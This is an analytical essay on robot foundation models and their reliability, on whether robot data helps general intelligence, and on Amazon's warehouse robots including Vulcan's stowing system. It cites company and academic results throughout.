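Google divides robot control between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that talks to the user, plans the steps, passes each one to a vision-language-action model and tracks progress until the task is done. The previous version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, had the same two-part structure. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, ER 2 processes video instead of the still images used by the earlier reasoning model, so it can detect a failure while the robot is still moving.

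Physical Intelligence puts both speeds into one network. The model described by Amin and colleagues generates the next sub-task in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup", before it outputs movements, and it updates this text less often than the movements. In the π0 experiments, sub-task commands from a human expert improved performance significantly, while those from a vision-language model helped less.

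In Helix, which the American humanoid maker Figure introduced in 2025, the slow model runs seven to nine times a second and passes a list of numbers, rather than words, to a much smaller network that outputs movements 200 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 similarly joins a vision-language module to a diffusion-based action generator. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, reports that a later version, GR00T N1.7, has a newer vision-language module and more training on human and simulated data. Replacing this module is a direct way to bring better software models to robots.

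Humanoids need a further division of control because they can fall over. The Unitree G1, a common research humanoid, has 29 joints without counting its hands: six in each leg, three in the waist and seven in each arm. *Physical AI* explains that a task model can specify what the arms and hands should do and leave the legs to a separate controller that reacts to the ground. If a foot has to do part of the job, such as pushing something aside, the task model has to specify that contact too.

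In *CLIFT* (2026), for example, a version of Google's action model sets the joint angles for the G1's arms and hands, the speed at which it should walk and the direction it should face. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, turns these targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright. The action model plans 1.6 seconds at a time and makes a new plan only when the old one is finished. The balance controller can respond to a push during that time. But if a hand enters the camera's view just after a plan begins, the action model will not respond until the next plan, so any faster reaction has to come from another part of the system.

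### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard even for a robot that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose that a task has 20 steps, that each succeeds with probability p, and that one failure ruins everything. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is p multiplied by itself 20 times:

- At 99% per step, 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so the robot completes about 82% of its attempts.
- At 95% per step, 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so it completes about 36%.

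A difference that would be hard to notice in a short demonstration more than halves the success rate of the whole task.

The steps of a task are rarely independent, and a policy that imitates demonstrations can fail more often than it would if they were. If the policy reaches slightly too far left, its next camera image will be unlike any in the demonstrations, because the demonstrators did not make that mistake. It is then more likely to err again, which takes it further from anything in its training. Roboticists call this compounding error. Amin and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell, who showed that in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the task's length.

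A robot that can recover from mistakes is more likely to finish a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 95% success rate. Without retries, the robot has a 36% chance of completing them all. If it notices every failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, the success rate for each step rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and the chance of completing all 20 rises to about 95%. If it can retry only half of its failures, that chance is about 59%. Teaching a robot to pick up a cup it has knocked over may therefore help more than teaching it to knock over fewer cups. But retrying helps only when the failure is reversible, and spilling coffee or a fall during a patient transfer is not.

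A policy cannot easily learn to correct mistakes from perfect demonstrations, which contain none. Black and colleagues therefore trained π0 in two stages. The first used a large and varied collection of recordings, including clumsy ones with mistakes and corrections. The second used a smaller set of smooth, consistent demonstrations of each task, from 5 hours for the simplest to 100 hours or more for the hardest. They wanted a policy that works efficiently and can still recover when something goes wrong.

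### Practice on real robots

A policy that only imitates its teachers is limited by them, even if it recovers well. Amin and colleagues tried to get past this limit by letting robots practise. Their policy, π∗0.6, continued learning on physical machines, whereas AIREC's learned by trial and error in simulation.

The robot first attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure and, in some attempts, takes over by teleoperation to correct a mistake. A separate network, the value function, then learns to predict how many time steps remain before the task is complete, with failed attempts counted as very long ones. Comparing its predictions over time shows which movements helped. For example, if the network predicts 100 remaining steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 30, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so those movements have an "advantage"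 of +20. If the robot had instead dropped a cup and still had 100 predicted steps to go, the advantage would be −50.

The main model then trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with an extra line of text that labels the advantage as positive or negative, based on a threshold for each task. Human corrections count as positive. Amin and colleagues admit that this is a simplification, since interrupting a robot is disruptive and even experts' corrections vary in quality. When the robot works, the program always supplies the positive label to prompt the model for better movements.

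They tested the method on a pair of arms with grippers and three cameras. Two rounds of practice folding T-shirts and shorts, with 300 attempts in each and no human corrections, raised the number of successful folds per hour by 50%. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. Output fell after the first round but had doubled after the second. For making espresso and folding a wider range of laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the wider range of laundry.

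These rates depend on what counts as success. Human raters judged several aspects of quality, and the robot had to finish within 200 seconds for an espresso or a T-shirt, 500 for a button-up shirt and 600 for a box. A robot that fumbles a sleeve can try again and still succeed if it finishes in time, but dropping the espresso machine's filter holder or spilling the coffee counts as a failure. Most box failures happened because the robot ran out of time, which is inconvenient in a factory but not dangerous.

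In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop the policy from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. This suggests that a specific fault may be correctable without collecting new demonstrations, although the experiment used a single orange T-shirt that always started flat on the table.

Physical Intelligence also ran the robot for 13 hours making espresso and for over two hours folding unfamiliar clothes in a new home. These runs show endurance, but their length does not measure the error rate. Amin and colleagues say the system is not fully autonomous, since people label the results, step in during practice and reset the scene between attempts. Each task also had its own specialised copy of the model, so the gain in reliability came with some loss of generality.

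### New bodies, homes and tasks

The case for generality rests on three kinds of transfer: to a different robot, to an unfamiliar place and to a new task.

Robot data are scarce, so it would be valuable to train a robot on recordings from other machines. In 2023, a large group of laboratories pooled recordings from 22 robots in a collection called Open X-Embodiment. *RoboColosseum* (2026) cites the resulting RT-X models as evidence that demonstrations from one robot can improve performance on another. In the original tests, a small model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than methods that laboratories with little data had developed for their own robots.

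π0 used part of the same collection, but about 91% of its training mixture came from Physical Intelligence's own recordings, roughly 10,000 hours on seven types of robot and 68 tasks. The benefit was clearest when data for the new task were short. After one hour of demonstrations of putting a plastic container in a microwave, π0 did significantly better than the competing models. After five hours it did about as well as they did. Earlier training across robots and tasks had saved some demonstrations, but it had not produced a skill that the others could not learn.

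Later models need less data to work on a new robot. According to Parada, Google can adapt the small version of Gemini Robotics 2, which runs on the robot itself, to a new two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial two-armed robot for which the company had collected no folding data. Experienced human operators achieved a similar rate when they first tried the task on that robot. The comparison is a fair test of transfer, but an operator's first try is a lower standard than practised performance.

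Working in unfamiliar homes is a different challenge, because the robot's body stays the same while the furniture, lighting and objects change. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5, introduced in April 2025, on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots, verbal instructions and the web. It then tested the robot on jobs such as clearing dishes and tidying a bedroom in three real homes that were not in the training data, with partial credit for each part of a job. In a related comparison, the model did about as well in test homes as a version trained on recordings from those homes. This is good evidence that variety in the training data can replace familiarity with a particular home. However, partial credit makes the robot look more useful than it was, because a person still has to finish any incomplete job.

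Claims about new tasks are the hardest to judge. π0.7's best-known example was putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives a success rate of 5% without human guidance and 95% with it. In the guided attempts, a person supplied much of the plan without taking over the robot's arms, so a count of physical interventions alone would leave out this help.

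The Decoder also questions how new the task was. Physical Intelligence found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, and recordings from a public dataset in which an arm opened an air fryer's drawer and put a bottle inside. The company considers these quite different from the test and argues that generalization means recombining familiar skills. That definition is reasonable, but it makes success on a "new" task less impressive. The company also concedes that the training data are too large and varied for anyone to be certain which tasks are truly new.

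Another result is less open to this objection. According to the company, a single π0.7 model matched the specialised π∗0.6 models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. This is partly because its training data included notes on the quality and speed of each recording, so the developers could use slow or failed attempts instead of throwing them away.

Robot models also seem to generalise better in perception than in movement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page gives the 2025 model a "progress score" of 0.83 on familiar tasks. The score was 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new wording and 0.70 on new tasks, but only 0.54 when the robot had to move in new ways. We would expect this pattern if a model learns much of how to recognise a cup from web data, but very little of how to pick one up.

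### Who did the testing

Physical Intelligence and Google produced almost all of these results themselves. Developers can choose tasks that suit their models, and even honest raters may be lenient towards a robot they have spent a year building. Google has at least published some unflattering numbers. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects the company's success rates for Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, using one type of hand for the first three tasks and a more dexterous one for the rest:

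| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pick up objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Pick up objects from a table | 68.4% |
| Pick up objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | 32% |

A robot that picks things up from the floor less than half the time would need frequent help in a private home.

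Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page calls it the company's most advanced vision-language-action model and claims "human-level dexterity". UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Google tested it on more than 200 tasks and found success rates 30–100% higher than the previous version's. These gains are relative, so a rise from 40% to 80% on a task would count as a 100% improvement, though the robot would still fail one time in five. The model also runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to every command.

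The most practical result comes from Mercedes-Benz factories, where Apollo 2 robots running the model achieved a 96% success rate. UA.News describes the work as assembling components, while kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* says that the robots autonomously sorted parts from shared containers into trays, in the order needed for a particular car. The second description is more specific, and sorting is easier than assembly. The robot is already quite good if 96% is the success rate for each tray, but if it is the rate for each part, a tray of 20 parts would be entirely correct only about 44% of the time. Kanishka Rao of DeepMind said that closing the remaining 4% would be difficult, and Parada said that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and a broad range of tasks.

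Independent tests exist but lag behind the newest models. *RoboArena* (2025) organised comparisons at seven academic institutions, which together ran more than 600 paired trials of seven general-purpose policies. The evaluators chose their own tasks and surroundings and did not know which policy was which, which removes two of the main sources of bias in company tests. However, the trials all used the same robot platform, so they give little evidence about transfer between different robots. They also rank the policies without showing whether even the best is reliable enough to use. Exame noted in April 2026 that robotics still had no widely accepted benchmark that outsiders could use to check claims such as those for π0.7.

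Physical Intelligence announced on 13 October, in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), that it would give outside developers better access to its latest models, letting them adapt the models with their own data and run them on their own robots. It advertises the models as a way to reduce the data and effort each new application needs. That claim is more modest than promising a robot that can do anything on request, and it fits the evidence better.

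Outside researchers use the older π0.5, whose code and weights have been public since September 2025. The top two entries in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated household work, built on it. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a 2026 entry that also built on π0.5. Despite the title, the final entry handed 14 of the 100 tasks to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, because Astra could solve some that the trained robot policy could not. The entry's developers call this a practical option in simulation, where a language model can work with its tools for hours.

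## Does physical work teach what text and simulation do not?

A body could be useful for reaching general intelligence without being necessary. The usual argument for this weaker claim is about data. A language model has read about the world but has never pushed on it, and robots at work could supply what it missed:

1. General intelligence needs a model of how the world responds to action.
2. Text does not contain enough of the information that such a model needs.
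3. Robots at work can gather the missing data.
4. What a model learns from these data carries over to other tasks, including non-physical ones.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Planning means predicting where each option would lead, and researchers call a learned program that makes such predictions a world model. But the "world" need not be physical. A software agent that edits a program has to predict what the edit will do, and it can check by running the program. Robots are relevant only if general intelligence needs a model of physical things in particular and there is no easier way to learn one.

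### What a four-year-old has seen

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, made the best-known case for premise 2 in early 2024. He compared the visual data that reach a child with the text used to train a large language model:

- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
- The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres. At 10 bytes per second each, they carry 20 million bytes a second.
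- 57.6 million × 20 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.
- A language model trained on 10¹³ tokens of about two bytes each has received 2 × 10¹³ bytes.

The child's total is more than 50 times larger. In later talks, LeCun assumed one byte per second for each fibre and a larger body of text, which makes the two totals roughly equal. The comparison evidently depends on guesses that can differ by a factor of ten.

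A bigger problem is that bytes do not measure information. By this count, an hour of staring at a wall sends as many bytes down the optic nerve as an hour in a playground. Most of what the eye receives is nearly identical to what it received a moment earlier, whereas people usually write to tell readers something they don't already know. LeCun replies that models can learn from video without labels because this redundancy gives them patterns to find. That is a good reason to think video is learnable, but it doesn't establish how much text would teach a model as much as an hour of video.

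Even if the calculation is accepted, it concerns only visual input. It supports training on video, which is abundant online, but does not show whether the learner must move.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argues in her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025) that AI lacks "spatial intelligence", the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space, and that even models trained on images are poor at estimating distances or rotating objects mentally. One of her examples of spatial intelligence is James Watson and Francis Crick's use of physical models to discover the structure of DNA. She wants world models that generate consistent three-dimensional scenes and update them when someone acts. Her company, World Labs, builds such models, so she has a stake in the argument. Her proposal also supports building better simulations at least as much as it supports putting robots to work.

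Language models have learned more from text than many people expected. Fellous and colleagues write that these models seem to have an internal model of the world despite learning from text alone, though they add that not everyone agrees. Even Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), admits that language models became proficient without the grounding in experience that everyone had thought necessary. The claim that physical work is a useful route to general intelligence therefore depends on what text leaves out and whether video can supply it.

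### A million hours of video, 62 hours of robot

Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues at Meta tested this in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. The training program hid parts of each video, and the network had to predict a numerical summary of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. It therefore did not have to predict details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

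They then froze that network and trained a second one on top of it, using just under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The second network learned how the summary of a scene changes when the gripper moves. The recordings included failures, and nobody had to label the tasks.

To use the system, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The program then chooses a movement as follows:

1. It turns the current camera image and the goal picture into numerical summaries, z_now and z_goal.
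2. It draws 800 candidate movements at random.
3. For each movement a, the network P predicts the resulting summary, and the program measures how far this is from the goal: ‖P(a, z_now) − z_goal‖.
4. It keeps the best candidates, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this ten times.
5. The robot makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

The researchers tested this on two arms in different laboratories, neither of which appeared in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model trained on over a million robot recordings, which they adapted using the full dataset that the 62 hours came from.

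| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

This is some evidence against premise 3, because the system with far fewer hours of robot data did better. But the robot was far from useful. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, so the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task needed nearly five minutes of computing. A person also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages of that task, which may explain why the robot did better at picking up and placing the cup than at just grasping it, though with 20 attempts per task the difference could also be due to chance. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before finding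 one that worked.

Later work has improved on V-JEPA 2, partly by using more robot data and larger models. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 public datasets containing 6,692 hours of robot action, more than 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2 used. Its models' prediction errors fell predictably as computing power increased. In object-handling tasks, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping something; smaller ones often opened it by accident. This was progress, since the robot received only a picture of the final result. However, the comparison varied model size and computing power, so it does not show how much the extra robot hours contributed. Performance also did not improve predictably with scale when the models used the original V-JEPA 2 video network, but it did with that network's successor, V-JEPA 2.1.

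The other way is to learn more from the same recordings. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises predictions around objects instead of small image patches. It succeeded in 86.1% of simulated arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, and its robot training data came from the same collection that V-JEPA 2 used. *D-JEPA* (2026) kept V-JEPA 2's planner and reports an increase in success rate from 64% to 81% on two tasks with a physical robot.

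Action data still teach a model things that video can't. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, point out that training a network only to predict its own summaries doesn't ensure that it keeps the details a robot needs. They also trained theirs to identify the action that caused each change and to match its summaries to the robot's measured position and motion. Adding the position and motion data improved planning on all four of their test tasks. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, cites similar evidence that a network must take actions into account to be useful for planning. So some action data seem necessary for controlling a robot, but the amount may be small if video has already taught the model most of what it needs.

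### The sense that cameras miss

Brooks thinks that video leaves out too much. His target is the plan, which he attributes to Figure and Tesla, of teaching humanoids manual skills from recordings of people at work. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had already found ways of capturing the information that matters in each.
2. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch.
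3. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
4. So learning from video alone will not produce dexterity.

Brooks's best evidence comes from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fails to pick up a match from the table and takes about four times as long to light one. Brooks adds that a hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, far more than robot hands have.

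But the woman did eventually light the match. She could still see, and could feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, so fingertip sensation may matter more for speed and reliability than for whether a task is possible. However, she had learned to handle matches when her fingertips still had feeling, and a robot that learns only from video has no experience of touch to draw on.

Brooks concluded in 2025 that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids. His argument still deserves consideration, but the timetable is much less well supported than the claim that touch matters.

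The useful-route claim depends on what touch teaches beyond dexterity. An AGI that must be able to cook or nurse clearly needs data about slipping and squeezing, but it is much less clear why one that only has to do non-physical work would need to know how a match feels. The data that only physical contact can provide are probably the least useful for work such as writing a contract or planning an experiment.

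### The 100,000-year gap

According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang are among those who expect training on large amounts of data to turn humanoids into factory workers or even surgeons within a few years. The roboticist Ken Goldberg disagrees about the timing. In his 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings he knew of held about one year of data.

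Goldberg doubts that simulation or video will close the gap. Simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that are very hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from it.

Three months later, the start-up Generalist claimed that data no longer limited robotics. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes a robot model trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling real objects, with 10,000 more hours added each week. By April 2026, when Generalist introduced GEN-1, the collection had passed half a million hours.

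A year has 8,760 hours, so these quantities can all go on one scale:

| Data | Hours | Years of non-stop recording |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data for V-JEPA 2 | 62 | 0.007 |
| Public datasets combined by Zholus and colleagues | 6,692 | 0.8 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 |
| 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day for a year | 5.84 million | 667 |
| Goldberg's 100,000 years | 876 million | 100,000 |

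The fifth row assumes a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day, 365 days a year, for a total of 5,840,000 robot-hours a year. That fleet would need 150 years to match the text and images, and 150,000 such robots would need one year. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need nearly 1,700 years. If its weekly collection doubled every six months, it would need about five and a half years.

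But there is little reason to treat 876 million hours as the real requirement. LeCun's four-year-old has been awake for less than two years and can already stack blocks and open drawers. Robot models can also build on what other models have learned from text and video. And the two calculations contradict each other if we take them as measures of information. A training set of the size LeCun assumed would take tens of thousands of years to read, yet by his count a small child's eyes take in far more data. Hours and bytes measure the amount of data, not how much a model can learn from it.

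Generalist's results suggest that the hours do help. The company compared GEN-0 with an identical model trained only on the task at hand. Pretraining on the large collection raised the success rate from 2% to 50% at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, from 13% to 81% at folding boxes and from 42% to 62% at packing phones. GEN-1 reached 99% on all three with about one hour of robot data for each, but it also had better training methods, so the additional data doesn't explain all of the improvement. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported 59% average success on ten short tasks after a single demonstration and 83% after five minutes of data. The announcement came without independent validation, as humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes.

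These numbers support premise 4 within robotics but undermine premise 3. According to the company, neither GEN-0 nor GEN-1 used any robot data in pretraining. The recordings came from people wearing cheap devices as they did millions of activities in homes, warehouses and elsewhere. If that works, the missing data can be collected without first putting robots to work. About 2,800 people working 40-hour weeks would produce as many hours in a year as the fleet of 1,000 robots, and their work would be more varied.

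### A million totes

Data from robots at work lacks variety. If moving one tote takes 30 seconds, a million repetitions fill more than 8,300 hours, which is more than all the robot action in the 23 public datasets. But after the first few thousand, more repetitions add little new information about the movement, and none about other tasks such as laundry.

Repetition does provide examples of rare events. If a tote slips once in 10,000 movements, a million movements include about 100 slips, enough to learn something about preventing them or recovering from them. This is valuable to the warehouse and could improve general skills a little, since objects also slip in other places, such as kitchens.

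Goldberg accepts that most industrial robots do work too repetitive to be useful for training. He proposes starting with jobs in which the objects vary, such as sorting parcels, and expanding into related skills. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, and used the data to help its robots learn stacking. To make the robots reliable enough to be commercially useful, the company combines learning with conventional engineering, and people help when a machine drops a package, which happens a few times an hour. This is a sensible way to finance data collection, but stacking parcels is only a small step from sorting them.

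Generalist says that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published comparison gives only modest support. Among one supplier's recordings, those of people doing whatever they liked led to prediction errors about 1% lower on tests of generalisation than those of set tasks. *La-JEPA* (2026) offers more striking evidence that hours of data alone do not determine performance. Its compact models did far better in simulated tests than LDA-1B, a model pretrained on more than 30,000 hours of human and robot data. More variety did not automatically help either. When one of its models trained on 50 tasks instead of 20, its success on the original 20 under varied conditions fell from 56.5% to 49.9%. A larger model might have had room for all 50, but skills clearly do not transfer automatically from one task to another.

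The value of each additional hour also falls as the collection grows. Generalist describes the error on a new task, L, as a power law in the amount of pretraining data, D:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D_c and α are constants fitted to the results for each task. If α were 0.1, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take roughly a thousand times as much data. That is the best case for more hours, because it assumes that the new data are as varied as the old, and data from a million more totes would not be that varied.

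The reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, however, thinks the next leap will come from agents that keep learning, not from more data made by people, according to the summary in *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (Harvey, 2026). A working robot could be such an agent, because it can correct its expectations each time it drops a tote. So could a software agent, which can run a program, see it fail and try again thousands of times a day without breaking anything.

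### Which way the learning has travelled

So far, most of the transfer has been from models trained on text, images and video into robotics. Generalist says that robotics has mainly built on vision-language models, and π0 followed instructions much better when it started from one. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) adds V-JEPA 2's video network to vision-language-action models so they can use what it learned from video. GEN-1 is a partial exception because Generalist trained it from scratch on physical data, but the skills it gained were also robot skills.

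There is little evidence of transfer in the other direction, from robot training to reasoning. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's video network to a language model and got leading results, for models of its size, on questions about what happens in videos, but the network had learned from internet video and had no robot training. In *PaLM-E* (2023), Danny Driess and colleagues trained language models on a mixture of text, pictures and robot tasks. The smallest lost 87% of its performance at generating language, and the largest lost 4%. Robot data were only part of the mixture and may not have caused the losses, but these results don't suggest that robot data improve reasoning.

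Generalist goes further and believes that machines will make sense of the knowledge on Wikipedia only once they have experienced the physical world. Its published tests cannot confirm this because they are of robots folding, packing and sweeping. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with physical data and one with an equal amount of other data, and compare them on law, mathematics or project planning. Until someone shows that physical data clearly improves performance on such tasks, premise 4 has decent support for physical tasks and almost none for the rest of general intelligence.

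The software-first view fits this pattern better, particularly if capable software can help build better robots. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems automate AI research first and run a robot economy afterwards. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect an intermediate stage in which AI systems direct human workers. Those workers could also wear recording devices like Generalist's, so software that was already very capable might produce robot training data as a by-product.

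Some of the results above show how software could speed up robotics. *Slot-JEPA* more than doubled a success rate with a better design, and an automated researcher could look for many more improvements like this. Zholus and colleagues found that their models' prediction errors, which a computer can measure on stored recordings, were a good guide to how well robots would perform. Researchers could use these errors to discard weak models before trying them on a robot.

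However, robotics also has delays that intelligence cannot remove. Somebody has to build the hands and measure how real materials slip and bend, and a test of 10,000 lifts takes as long as the robot needs to perform them. If Brooks is right about touch, even a brilliant software AGI would start with very few recordings of touch and could collect the rest only as fast as people and robots can move.

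## Robots in warehouses: tasks, scale and injuries

Most warehouse robots have no hands. Most of Amazon's are small platforms that carry whole shelving units, according to Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026). Amazon operates more robots than any other organisation and delivered its millionth to a site in Japan in June 2025. It says the fleet is spread across more than 300 sites. AWSInsider's *The Rise of Amazon AI Robots* (2025) describes the million as all robots deployed since 2012, so it may include some that Amazon has since scrapped.

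### Shelves that come to people

In a conventional warehouse, workers walk the aisles to collect the items in an order, while in a robotic one they stand at a station and robots bring the shelves to them. These robots navigate by a grid of floor markers, and Amazon's Hercules model can lift 1,250 pounds (567 kg). IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) notes that many mobile robots work in areas that staff are not allowed to enter. Proteus, a cart-moving robot that Amazon introduced in 2022, can steer around people. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* reports that a new version, which takes instructions in everyday language, is still in laboratory tests and should reach Europe in the first half of 2027.

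Markers and standard shelves make each journey simple, but robots still get in one another's way. Amazon coordinates the traffic with a set of AI models called DeepFleet, which it said at the launch would cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. In *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon Robotics describes four designs trained on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of robots. One design uses data on a single robot and its neighbours, while another treats the whole floor as a picture. The paper compares how well the designs make predictions, but a model that can predict a traffic jam may not be able to prevent it, so the 10% remains the company's own claim. The figure also covers only travel, so if a robot spends half its time travelling and half waiting at stations, the cut would free 5% of its day.

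### Vulcan and the fabric shelves

Amazon's robot arms do more varied work. Infobae describes three that mostly sort and pack. Robin lifts single packages out of messy piles with eight suction cups, Cardinal packs parcels of up to 50 pounds into carts, and Sparrow recognises products and refills partly empty containers.

Vulcan, which Amazon introduced in 2025, also senses force. One version puts items into fabric shelving units, a task called stowing that Amazon's workers do by hand more than 14 billion times a year. A single warehouse can hold over a million different products, and elastic bands across the front of each bin keep them from falling out. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe how the system works:

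1. A person takes items out of totes, checks them, sets aside unsuitable ones such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One person supplies three robot stations.
2. Each station stores up to 32 items in a wall of slots.
3. When a shelving unit arrives, cameras photograph its bins. Learned models work out what is behind the bands and how much room the robot could make.
4. A planning program chooses an item, a bin and a way of getting one into the other.
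5. One machine pulls the bands aside. Another grips the item between two small conveyor belts and, if necessary, pushes the bin's contents over with a thin aluminium plank while sensors measure the resistance.
6. The belts feed the item into the gap. If the robot detects that the item does not fit, it takes it back for another try.

Human observers checked the outcomes of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse:

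| Outcome | All attempts | Into free space | After pushing contents aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Item kept for another try | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

Most defects were items that fell on the floor. The robot damaged something in 0.24% of attempts, often a book whose pages folded back as it went in.

Force sensing improved the system's estimates of available space, but less than one might expect. From images alone, the system underestimated the space by 36 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 40 mm. After it had felt the contents give way, the average error was close to zero, but the standard deviation was still 34 mm. Soft items are also hard to feel, and one bagged toy bent over the edge of its bin and slid to the floor without the robot noticing. These results fit Brooks's claim that touch matters, but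 Hudson and colleagues think that the robot also needs to watch the insertion as it happens.

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor, who also had to handle the items the robots could not take. Still, one person supplying three robot stations at 224 items an hour each supports 672 stows an hour, nearly three times what the same person could do by hand. This leaves out the staff who maintain the machines and clear up after them. At 224 successful stows an hour, the defect rate in the table would mean about 13 defects an hour at each station, or one every five minutes. Hudson and colleagues do not report how often someone had to clear a jam or restart a station.

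The planner in these trials followed a simple rule: use free space first, and put the largest item into the smallest space that fits. A newer planner estimates each option's chance of success, p, and chooses the one with the highest expected stowing rate:

expected rate = p × (N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N/(T + t₀)

N is the number of items stowed so far and T the time taken. A success takes t₁ and a failure t₀. Suppose that a station has stowed 62 items in 1,000 seconds, which is 223.2 an hour. With the average success rates above, and average times of about 11 to 14 seconds for a success and 18 to 20 for a failed try, the options compare as follows:

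- Putting an item into free space raises the expected rate to 223.9.
- Pushing the contents aside first lowers it to 222.1.
- Sending the shelving unit away, and waiting six seconds for the next, lowers it to 221.9.

When no free space is left, the risky push is therefore slightly better than giving up. But in the formula, a broken vase counts as no worse than a harmless retry that takes the same time. Hudson and colleagues accept that some failures matter more than others, and say that reducing defects now needs more attention than increasing speed.

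In a short test at one station, the newer planner raised the rate from 308 to 326 items an hour, a gain of 6% (the paper reports 7%). Both rates are far above the monthly average of 224, so the test is a poor predictor of the rate over a month.

Vulcan may be most useful for the shelves people find hardest to reach. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, human stowers would work 4.5% faster and no longer need step ladders.

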